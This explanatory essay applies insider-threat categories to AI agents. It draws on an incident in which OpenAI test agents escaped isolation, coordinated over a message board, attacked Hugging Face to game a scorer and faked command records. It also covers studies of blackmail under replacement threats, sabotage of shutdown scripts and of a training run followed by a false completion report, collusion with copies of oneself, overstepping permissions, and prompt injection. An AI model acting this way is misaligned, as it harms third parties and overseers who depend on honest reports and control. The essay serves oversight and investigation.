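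After a television drama about the subpostmasters' campaign caused an outcry in 2024, Parliament passed a law to exonerate those convicted. This was a reasonable response to so many unsafe convictions, but it didn't establish what had happened at each branch. A few subpostmasters may have taken money, but if the main evidence against them came from Horizon, nobody can now reliably identify them.

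It is also unclear how culpable the accusers were. Roughly, a finding that they "knew" would mean they deliberately used false evidence, while a finding that they "should have known" would mean they carelessly failed to check it. As of his July 2026 update, Williams had not published the rest of his report. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police are waiting for it before they recommend any charges.

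CERT's researchers treat a conviction as good evidence that someone was a malicious insider, and it usually is. But a British collection of cases built on the same rule would have included many wrongly convicted subpostmasters, most of them classified as fraudsters. Its statistics might then have made long-serving branch managers look unusually likely to steal.

### Who tested the opposite explanation

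In all four cases, the first record fitted more than one explanation, and the evidence that helped most came from somewhere else.

| Case | What first needed explaining | What the rejected explanation couldn't easily account for | Who tested the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | A lockout after the company disabled his account | Code that looked up his account and locked out everyone else | A jury, after a contested trial |
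| Sharp | Downloads from a hidden address | A connection from his home during the theft | The company and the FBI |
| Dallas | Deletion of police evidence | A half-finished restoration and a prompt admission | Police, the city and a law firm |
| Horizon | A shortfall at a branch | Many similar shortfalls caused by the same software | A public inquiry, years after the convictions |

Lu and Sharp left evidence of what they were trying to do. The Dallas technician couldn't produce similar evidence that he meant no harm, because nobody leaves a file proving that he didn't mean to delete something. Investigators could only look for malice and fail to find it, so their finding is less certain than a conviction based on good evidence. An organization that demands proof of innocence from people like him will punish many of them for sabotage.

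Investigators' own interests also affected how hard they looked. The Post Office, which had the best access to the evidence, had to either blame subpostmasters or admit that the accounts of its whole network were suspect. Dallas had mixed incentives. A rogue employee would have made its managers look better, so their acceptance that he had made a mistake is somewhat more believable. But a mistake was also less alarming than a city employee destroying evidence on purpose. Kirkland & Ellis had more independence than any investigator inside the department, because they chose their own witnesses and documents and their fee didn't depend on the outcome.

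According to Fox 4 News, the law firm's independent report cost Dallas $500,000, and few employers would spend that much to find out why one database disappeared. Some of the most useful checks cost much less. Reading the kill switch, looking up one network address or comparing a branch's figures with a delivery receipt might take an afternoon, provided somebody asks what the evidence would look like if the favoured explanation were wrong.

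These cases are a poor guide to how often investigators get the answer right, because all four became public after large losses or a long campaign. Smaller mistakes are much easier to miss. If a shop wrongly dismisses one cashier because of a faulty till, there are not 999 other cases to make anyone look again.

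## Applying the insider categories to AI agents

Horizon would not count as an insider, because Post Office staff decided what to do with its figures. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts, is harder to classify. A retailer could give an agent the ticket for emptying the test copy. The agent would log in, choose a command and run it, and the access log would record its account just as it recorded the administrator's.

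### Replacing "person" with "entity"

Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer argue that existing ideas about insiders already cover AI systems. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, they define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". An organization shows trust by giving someone access to things it values, and an insider exploits that access, or intends to, for unauthorised purposes. They say the definition works for AI if we replace "person" with "entity".

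Their case rests on similarities between people and AI systems. Both have biases, make mistakes, can be manipulated by outsiders and can do harm unwittingly. Nobody can explain an AI system's behaviour directly from its code, and human behaviour has no such direct explanation either. The main difference they see is that most AI systems can't yet do much directly to buildings or people.

How well the term "insider" fits an AI agent depends on the definition. CERT's definition requires only that someone has or had authorized access, and an agent with an account clearly meets that test. Martin and Mercer's definition also requires a betrayal of trust, which is much harder to establish for software. They say AI systems can cause harm intentionally, but their example is a system that a hostile state or criminals have subverted, which is more like a stolen account or a deceived employee than a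 saboteur with a grudge. They had few real cases to draw on in 2025, and the one they mention is a robot that "kidnapped" 12 other robots.

According to SecureWorld, the AI material in CISA's September 2026 guide, the US government's main guide for employers, covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees but not the risk from an organization's own AI systems. SecureWorld calls this a reasonable starting point but warns that employers who rely on the guide for agents will have a blind spot. Rex Booth of SailPoint would count AI agents as insiders alongside contractors and vendors. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust points out that agents with broad, lasting permissions can expose data without any human intending it. Both companies sell access-control products, but Haber's point is hard to dispute.

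### Does an agent have a mind or a duty?

One objection to applying these categories to AI agents is that malice is a state of mind and negligence, in law, is a breach of a duty to take care. If an agent has no mind, it can't be malicious, and if it has no duty of care, it can't be negligent. These labels could also lead people to blame the agent and stop looking at whoever built it or gave it access.

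The objection about duty holds for blame. An agent has no wages or liberty to lose, so there is no point in prosecuting it. But negligence in the narrower sense of disregarding a known rule or risk can still apply. Investigators can check whether the rule was in the text the agent was working from and whether the agent then broke it, regardless of whether it owed anyone a duty.

The objection about minds is harder to answer, because no log can show whether an agent has wishes. But investigators can't observe an employee's wishes either, so they infer her intent from what she did and what she knew. The same inference works for an agent if "intent" means only that the agent chooses an action because of its expected result.

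An experiment in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing for intent in this sense. AI models read records in which another model had refused an instruction from its operator, the person or organization running it, and had to label each record as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always non-compliant. Some prompts said that developers would train future models out of the behaviour in the non-compliant records, while others said they would do this with the compliant records.

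Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts when the correct label would have discouraged refusals. When the consequence was reversed, it did so in 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% with the same reversal. The records were the same each time, so the stated consequence must have influenced the labels, which doesn't happen with mechanical faults such as those in a lift.

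Models from other companies showed a much smaller effect, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen records about causes that Claude models tend to defend, such as refusing to help with mass surveillance, so the results aren't a ranking of companies. The experiment shows that "the agent did this in order to bring about that" can be a testable claim, which is all an investigator needs to tell a mistake from a deliberate act. It doesn't show that any model is conscious or deserves blame.

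### Agents that err, take shortcuts or follow strangers

Suppose the retailer's agent deletes the live database instead of the test copy. If the shared name misled it, the deletion was an accident. If its instructions required a colleague to review the command, and the record shows that it read them and went ahead without the review, it was negligent in the narrow sense. If it followed an instruction that an outsider had planted in a document it was reading, an attack known as prompt injection, it was a deceived insider.

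Real incidents are harder to classify. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the attack also describes earlier, smaller events. Agents were allowed to install software from a package server, and from May some of them also used it to leave messages for one another. On 4 July their heavy activity took the server offline. The outage looks like an accident, since it cut off their own message channel and nothing suggests that they wanted it. But they caused it while using the server in ways nobody had authorised. A person who did the same would probably count as negligent if she knew that her activity might overload the server.

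Another agent, knowingly or not, went beyond its permissions to finish a job. During training, OpenAI told it to publish a post on a test website and set the post's "updated" time to exactly noon on a certain day. The website had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that it could get full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time.

This looks like a non-malicious violation, but OpenAI doesn't say that anyone had forbidden the agent to take control of the machine. An employee would know without being told that she shouldn't do this to fix the date on a post. If the agent didn't understand that, it didn't knowingly break a rule, and the episode is closer to an accident with alarming side effects. OpenAI's other example is clearer because the agent broke a condition of the task itself. OpenAI had asked it to recreate a piece of software without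 access to the original, and the agent got into the place where the original was stored and copied it.

The agents' message board also shows how hard it is to apply the deceived category. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one agent received a message that seemed to carry another agent's digital signature. It considered verifying the signature but ran the script without doing so. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, doesn't say that the signature was false. If it was, this agent would resemble an employee who is both deceived and negligent, such as one who wonders whether a caller is really from the IT department but gives him her password anyway.

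Agents also followed instructions from one another that were unrelated to their assigned tasks. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes of the July attack. "Deceived" is a poor label for these agents, because the messages were usually open about their purpose. An employee who knowingly joins a colleague's scheme has been recruited. CISA's "collusive" category is the nearest match, although CISA reserves it for insiders who work with an outside attacker.

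Lynch and colleagues built a simulation in which deception and complicity are harder to separate. Marcus, a fictional founder closing his company, asks an AI agent on his laptop to tidy the accounts. He says that a $35,000 payment to him in the file is out of date and left over from a planning exercise. In one run, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, replaced the payment line with a vague one about closing costs. It had already seen the lawyer's instruction not to send investors any figure without her approval, and an investor's question about missing money. It refused when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment.

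GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs. Marcus did lie to it, but it had enough information to doubt him, so "deceived" is at best a partial explanation. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 instead warned the lawyer or the investors from his laptop without permission. Lynch and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the agent could be wrong about its user's guilt and can't take the warning back.

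### Malice at Hugging Face?

The July attack is the best-documented case of AI agents breaking rules on a large scale. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in environments meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They got into parts of the systems that run its service and downloaded private code.

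Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents reasoned. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which include each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. METR bases its descriptions of what an agent wanted or knew on this text and the agent's actions.

Many of the agents on the message board had been given impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit couldn't produce the required result. They had already worked out the secret string that counted as proof of success, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have just submitted the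 string.

METR had AI models sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
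| Resetting the software they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other attempts. OpenAI's report emphasizes the second motive and says the agents looked for solutions online to cheat. The difference matters little for judging malice, because both are ways of getting credit for work the agents hadn't done.

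METR's transcripts show that some agents recognised the attack was unauthorised, contrary to early accounts such as Fortune (2026), which reported that the agents might not even have considered it cheating. One agent wrote that its user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. The transcripts also support Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, whom Fortune quoted as saying that an agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent kept going but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in and none alerted a human.

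The evidence of malice is weak if malice means a wish to harm. But malice can also mean seeking gain at the organization's expense, and these agents tried to get passing scores by deception. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a false score could have led it to misjudge how dangerous the model was. An employee who faked a safety test for a bonus would be committing fraud. The comparison is imperfect because an agent gains nothing from a passing score, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others.

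The category of non-malicious violation fits the agents' reasoning about Hugging Face quite well. They knowingly went out of bounds to finish an assignment, and human teams that skip required reviews also use "peers doing it" as a reason. But people who break a rule for convenience usually get the work done and don't falsify records, whereas fooling the scorer would have left the task undone.

The intrusion is probably best classified as a deliberate violation with no apparent wish to harm, and the plan to fool the scorer as attempted fraud. Someone who thinks software can't have intentions may prefer to call the conduct neither malicious nor negligent, but would still need to record that the agents recognised the limit and went past it. The intrusion is serious even without malice, because an engineer who broke into another company to finish a project would be committing a crime.

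OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended", meaning that OpenAI didn't intend them. In the vocabulary of insider threats, the word could suggest an accident, but the agents chose these actions step by step. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions more precisely as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The agents were also insiders only at OpenAI, which had given them accounts and a place to work. Hugging Face had given them no access, so for Hugging Face this was an attack by outsiders using other people's credentials. Its investigators would not have found the source by looking for a malicious employee of their own.

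The agents' attempts at concealment are ambiguous too. About 7% of METR's transcripts contain faked records of commands, though METR saw only small tests of the method. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. Concealment before the harm is a strong sign of sabotage in a human case, but here it mostly fits an attempt to fool a scorer.

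METR's findings have limits. It says that it didn't have time to check the table of reasons carefully and that some transcripts were incomplete. It also relied on AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack, although the other, an internal prototype, did most of the attacking. A company investigating an employee would avoid that kind of conflict of interest, and METR acknowledges that it would have been hard to tell if GPT-5.6 had misled it.

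### Blackmail and sabotage in simulations

The agents at Hugging Face showed little sign of wanting to hurt anyone. Anthropic had looked for more hostile behaviour in 2025, in experiments on what it called "agentic misalignment". Benjamin Wright, a co-author of the research, told VentureBeat that the term covers AI models that "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals", including actions against the company they work for.

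In the best-known scenario, a model acting as an agent learns that an engineer plans to take it offline and replace it, and that the engineer is having an affair. The researchers tested whether it would threaten to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat reported rates of 65% to 96% for leading models that faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict between their goals and the company's. In a more extreme scenario, the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

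We would call a person who did this a malicious insider. But these rates come from situations designed to encourage blackmail, and Anthropic called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived". They show that the models could do this under pressure, but they don't measure how often an agent at an ordinary company would.

The models may also have been playing a part. Anthropic's later research, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that Claude 4 treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems do in the fiction it had learned from. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. MITRE's volunteers were also playing a part when they stole documents, but they knew it was an experiment, whereas an agent that can't tell a story from a real office would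 send the blackmail email to a real person.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test and never engaged in blackmail. A perfect score may not reflect a real change in behavior, because developers can train a model to pass a particular test. Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios similar to this one. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, yet it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The later models didn't train on those scenarios, so their perfect scores are better evidence that their behavior changed.

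The researchers also found that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptation reduced its rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the transcripts also explained its values.

Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in 2026 and found several. In one simulation, an agent works for an AI company on a project that would remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent has already objected twice, and the project lead has restricted its posting in the team's discussion channel and told it that the decision is final. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the training would have no effect, then reported that the training had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

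This case resembles sabotage more than any of the others. The agent knew what the team wanted, deliberately thwarted it and hid what it had done. It acted out of a principled objection rather than revenge, but a person with the same motive would still be a saboteur. The order of events also matches CERT's account of disgruntled employees, in which an unmet expectation and a sanction come before the attack. However, the researchers wrote the sanction into the scenario, so the match is not evidence that sanctions provoke agents.

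Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. Ten other models never did so secretly in a combined 200 runs, though many interfered and told the team, including GPT-5.5 in 7 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13. Twenty runs per model is a small sample, so a model that secretly sabotaged the project 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no secret sabotage.

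Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It behaved secretly about as often in those runs as in the others, but there were too few runs to tell whether suspicion affected it. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini and adjusting it, so other models might fail in scenarios that nobody adjusted for them.

They mention one real incident. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. This was coercion, but the agent was an outsider to the project, with no more access than any member of the public.

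### The people around the agent

However we classify an agent's conduct, some of the responsibility lies with people, who can be negligent or malicious. Three roles matter in most cases: whoever gave the agent its access, the operator that runs it, and the developer that trained it. In OpenAI's case, the company filled all three roles.

| Role | What OpenAI did | What the retailer's case might involve |
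|---|---|---|
| Granting access | Gave many test runs the same shared login | An employee lets the agent delete live data when it needs only the test copy |
| Operating | Set impossible tasks by mistake and ran them with some safeguards off | The company gives both databases the same name and doesn't enforce reviews |
| Developing | Rewarded agents in training for going out of bounds | The supplier trains a model to get round obstacles instead of reporting them |

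The operator's mistakes were serious. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents with tasks they could solve evidently had much less reason to look for a workaround.

OpenAI also had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. The tests resumed two days later, after OpenAI made some repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of them could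 have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board at the time.

A human manager who saw these alerts and let the work continue could be classed as a negligent insider, depending on what he knew. The shared login made it harder to tell which agent did what, as shared passwords do with people.

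The developer's contribution is harder to see because it happened months before the attack. OpenAI's automatic system rewarded the agent in the training examples with the altered post and the copied software. This made similar behaviour more likely later, so the attack shouldn't have been very surprising. OpenAI found that this sort of probing increased over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

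OpenAI argues that the circumstances were unusual. In its preliminary experiments, agents with the instructions and software it supplies to customers attacked out-of-scope systems less than 1% as often as agents in the research setup. If that holds up, ordinary customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way. OpenAI has an interest in the result, as the Dallas managers had in theirs, though it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR's investigation did not cover training, safeguards or OpenAI's response. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

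The agents' choices still matter even if the operator or the developer is to blame. One agent in the same environment, with access to the same message board, read the plan and did not take part. If the setup had fully determined the outcome, that agent would have joined the others. If an employee deliberately tells an agent to wipe the live database, the employee is the malicious insider and the agent is her tool, even if it never learns why she asked.

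## Which investigative practices carry over to AI agents

Investigators developed their methods for people, so each method relies on some fact about people. Door records help because a person can be in only one place at a time, and baselines help because people have habits. A method carries over to AI agents only if the fact behind it, or a good substitute, is also true of agents.

### One identity for each agent

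Companies give employees separate accounts so that a log entry points to one person, and agents need separate accounts for the same reason. Systems often log an agent's request as if the user had made it, so if the retailer's agent borrowed the administrator's login and deleted the live database, she would be the first suspect. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes this logging problem and proposes a credential that names both the person who delegated the job and the agent that did it.

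A single agent is harder to define than a single employee, because a company can run thousands of copies with the same instructions at once. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the model, the agent (a model set up with particular instructions and tools), the workload (one running copy) and the permission that somebody delegated to it. After a deletion, an investigator needs the workload to identify which copy ran the command, the agent to see its instructions, the model to find other agents that may have the same fault, and the delegated permission to trace the action back to a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends identifiers that can tell identical copies apart. The login that many of OpenAI's test runs shared before the Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem with not having them.

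The technology for this is immature. Agents often pass work to other agents, and *AI Identity* finds no deployed standard for checking a chain of handovers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire and that an agent can't transfer. In February 2026 NIST (2026) was still asking the public how organizations should identify, authorize and audit agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* says the aim is to trace each action to an agent and then to the person who delegated the permission. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

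### Logs and timelines

Investigators want logs that the suspect can't edit, and they need the same for agents. An agent with full control of a machine, like the one that changed the time on a post, could also alter the machine's logs, whether to hide something or to free disk space. Sending each entry immediately to a server that the agent can't reach protects the logs in either case.

Log entries should come from the systems that carry out the agent's commands, not from the agent's own account. Some agents in the Hugging Face case faked records of commands, so a transcript alone doesn't prove that a command ran.

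An agent's log can hold a complete record of what the agent was shown, which a person's log never does. Nobody can know which window the retailer's administrator was looking at when she ran the script. If an agent had run it, the log could have contained the exact text that named the server, but it would not show whether the agent took that text into account.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and the companies running agents keep the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, along with the model's version and settings. They illustrate the need for these records with EchoLeak, a flaw in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook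 the instructions for its user's, which would make it a deceived insider, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, which would be much more worrying.

These records can disappear quickly. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, and not at all for some approved customers, so a company that rents a model should keep its own copy of what it sent and received.

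Merged timelines carry over with little change, but they need extra rows for new model versions, edited prompts and newly connected tools. These are the equivalent of events in a person's personnel file, such as an appraisal or a dismissal.

### Access and the written task

Least privilege means giving each account only the access that its job requires. It works with people because it limits the damage whatever their motive, so it should work with agents even if nobody settles whether they have motives. But agents often inherit all the permissions of the employee who uses them, according to the sponsored post on ISACA's website. The post also describes an extension called "least agency", which limits what an agent may do, how often, and where. Limiting frequency matters more for an agent than for a person, since an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone checks.

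Comparing an act with the written task may work better for agents than for people. The administrator's ticket was only partial evidence, because her manager could have added something in the corridor. An agent's instructions usually reach it as text, which the company can save. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes three kinds of mismatch between a request and an action:

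- The agent uses the wrong tool. A user asks it to request $30, and it prepares to send money instead.
- The agent uses the right tool with the wrong details, such as the right delete command on the wrong server.
- The agent fills a gap in the request with an assumption. In one example, it takes a vague instruction as permission to pay overdue tickets.

In the retailer's case, a "wrong details" mismatch would suggest an accident. If the ticket had said only "clean up the old database", the mismatch would be an assumption, and whoever wrote the ticket would share the fault. This kind of comparison shows what went wrong but not why, since a saboteur could choose the wrong server on purpose.

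### Baselines

A baseline of normal behavior helps with people because they have fairly stable hours, roles and habits. Agents can work at any hour, and a company can give one a new job with a one-sentence instruction, so working at an odd time or opening an unfamiliar file is weaker evidence than it would be for an employee.

Changes to the model or its instructions can also suddenly make an old baseline useless. Ezell and colleagues describe an update on 25 April 2025 that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial. The next month, an edit to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In each case, investigators who compared the system with its behaviour a month earlier would have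 seen a sharp change but learned little from it until they checked the change log.

Irrelevant material can change how an AI model behaves. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 simulated situations and collected 628,653 samples. It varied 12 conditions independently and measured how often a model did something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the model. Adding unrelated content made Anthropic's models misbehave more often and Meta's less often, while Google's hardly changed. A misbehaviour rate measured in a tidy test folder may therefore not apply in a cluttered real one.

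A company can establish a baseline for an agent faster than for a new employee, because it can run a new version of the agent on several thousand standard tasks before releasing it. The baseline applies only to that version with those instructions and tools, so the company has to make a new one after every change. The Singapore Consensus similarly proposes that a material change to a model should trigger a fresh check of the agent's credentials.

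### A second pair of eyes

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a dangerous action alone. Dallas adopted it after its data loss. It works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time, and because a saboteur would have to recruit the second person.

Neither reason can be relied on if both parties are copies of one model. Suppose an agent picks the wrong database in 2% of deletions and an independent reviewer misses 10% of these errors. The pair then deletes the wrong database in 0.2% of jobs, or one in 500. If the reviewer is a copy that misreads the shared name in the same way and misses 80% of the errors, the figure is 1.6%, or about one in 60. The review would catch few of the errors, although the log would show that a second party had approved every deletion.

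A model may also cover up tampering by another instance of itself. In one experiment in *Why did my model do that?*, DeepSeek R1 took a simple maths test and then had to report anything suspicious. During the test it found a note, supposedly from an earlier instance of itself, saying that instance had made the questions too easy so that nobody could accurately assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 sometimes concealed this. It did so much less often when the note came from a whistleblowing developer, and only once in 86 runs when the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun. The other models in the experiment didn't favour an earlier instance in this way, so the behaviour may be peculiar to R1.

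Separation of duties carries over if the second party is a person or a sufficiently different model. Models from different companies may still share weaknesses because they are trained on much of the same text. A company should therefore measure how often its reviewer catches the agent's actual mistakes.

### Stressors, screening and punishment

The critical pathway treats debts, divorce and demotion as warnings because they change what people want. An agent has no debts or marriage, so the closest equivalents are conditions in the text it reads. *Propensity Inference* tested several of these conditions.

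Threats to replace or restrict the model tended to increase misbehaviour, in line with Anthropic's earlier blackmail experiments, but the effect varied between models and situations. Giving the model a goal of its own, or putting it in conflict with what people wanted, increased misbehaviour much more reliably. In cases where either had a clear effect, that effect was an increase 92% of the time. An investigator should therefore look at what the agent had to achieve and what stood in its way before looking for anything resembling a grievance.

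The conflict results also need careful reading. The recent Claude models reacted most strongly, and the largest effects came from a scenario in which a user wanted to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. The models often asked the user to clarify instead of sending it. Järviniemi and colleagues counted this as misbehaviour but thought the models' reasons might be benign.

The practice of checking people before granting them access carries over to AI agents. The evidence for personality screening is weak even for people, and a questionnaire makes less sense for an agent, whose answers can change with the wording of its instructions. But an employer can put an agent in a tempting situation a thousand times and count how often it misbehaves, which it can't do with an applicant. RUSI's commentary on AI insiders calls checks of this sort "pre-trust measures" and argues that the principle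 applies to AI systems as well as people.

Deterrence depends on someone fearing a loss. Järviniemi and colleagues found that hinting to a model that a person would review its actions had a weak and inconsistent effect. Punishment is even less useful, because the copy that did the damage has usually stopped running. Retraining the model may change how later copies behave, but that is a repair rather than a punishment. A threat of retraining could even backfire, as it seems to have done with the Claude models that mislabelled records.

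People who instruct agents can still be deterred. If an employee tells an agent to wipe a database, the log of that instruction and the prospect of dismissal should discourage the next employee from trying it.

### Earlier breaches and test records

Agents don't quarrel or come in late, but they do commit small breaches, and some developers and buyers test them heavily. Investigators could use records of these breaches and tests the way they use concerning behaviour in people.

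Marshall Heilman, chief executive of DTEX, claims in SecurityInfoWatch's *Why AI Is Becoming the Enterprise's Most Dangerous Insider* (2026) that drift from normal behaviour, by people or AI, is "almost always visible before the incident occurs". He gives no data, and his company sells software that looks for such drift. The Hugging Face case fits his claim, because OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages for weeks. But one case can't show how many agents commit small breaches that lead to nothing, and the lists of warning signs for human insiders had the same weakness.

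A breach by one copy of an agent is evidence about every copy with the same model, instructions and tools, whereas one administrator's carelessness is little evidence about her colleagues. Companies can therefore estimate how often an agent will commit a particular breach. If an agent deletes the wrong database in 20 of 1,000 rehearsals and never shows any sign of doing it deliberately, a mistake is the obvious first explanation when it does so in real use.

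An agent with a clean test record may still commit breaches in use. If it commits none in 1,000 independent tests, its true breach rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that does 10,000 jobs a month would commit about 30 breaches a month.

Models might also not behave the same way in real work as in tests, because they can suspect they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newest Claude models in their study often remarked that they might be in a test. But in *Why did my model do that?*, Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model, sometimes noticed that a scenario looked artificial and behaved almost identically whether or not it said so.

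Another problem is that researchers often adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves. Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no misbehaviour in their first versions. Suppose researchers keep rewriting a scenario in which an agent faces replacement until the agent misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. This is weak evidence of self-preservation, because the researchers tuned every other detail to the version with the threat, so almost any change would probably have lowered the rate. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions. Even so, they warn that their situations remain less natural than real work.

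Earlier breaches and test records can therefore replace concerning behaviour when deciding how much access to give an agent and which explanation to consider first, but they can't show why it took a particular action.

### Replay

Investigators can replay an AI agent's actions by restoring the starting point, changing one condition, running the agent many times and comparing how often the behavior occurs with and without the change. This comes close to an experiment they can't run on a person, such as putting the retailer's administrator back at her desk at 18:51, giving the two databases different names and seeing whether she still deletes the live one.

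Suppose the retailer's agent deletes the live database in 120 of 1,000 replays with the original names, and in none of 1,000 when the names are different. The shared name is then almost certainly part of the cause, and the deletion looks like an accident. If changing the names had no effect but removing a line about the agent's replacement cut the rate to zero, the deletion would look deliberate, which would be a much more serious problem for the retailer.

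The best-known study of this kind, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), re-examined a claim that AI models resist being switched off. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. Google's AI laboratory built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its own models.

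The model had to run a command repeatedly to collect maths problems, and submit its answers only at the end. On the third use of the command, it received a notice that the next use would shut it down. Obeying therefore meant losing the chance to submit any answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to use the command again. They ran each version 1,000 times:

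| Instructions to the model | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with a warning that a shutdown notice may appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

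The first figure, 93%, includes runs without sabotage. In many of those, the model tried to submit the answers early or save them, and even looking around before complying counted as a failure. In some runs of the second version, though, the model tried to rename the shutdown script or make it unusable after being instructed to comply.

Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. The experiment supports this well, because either clarifying the priorities or removing the conflict eliminated the behaviour. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions, which makes the result more convincing because Google has an interest in an innocent explanation for Gemini's behaviour.

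The threat to wipe the model is weaker evidence than it appears, because Google DeepMind added it only to the clearest instructions, which were already producing perfect compliance. A small wish to survive might not have been strong enough to override instructions that clear. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been more informative, because the rate could have risen or fallen.

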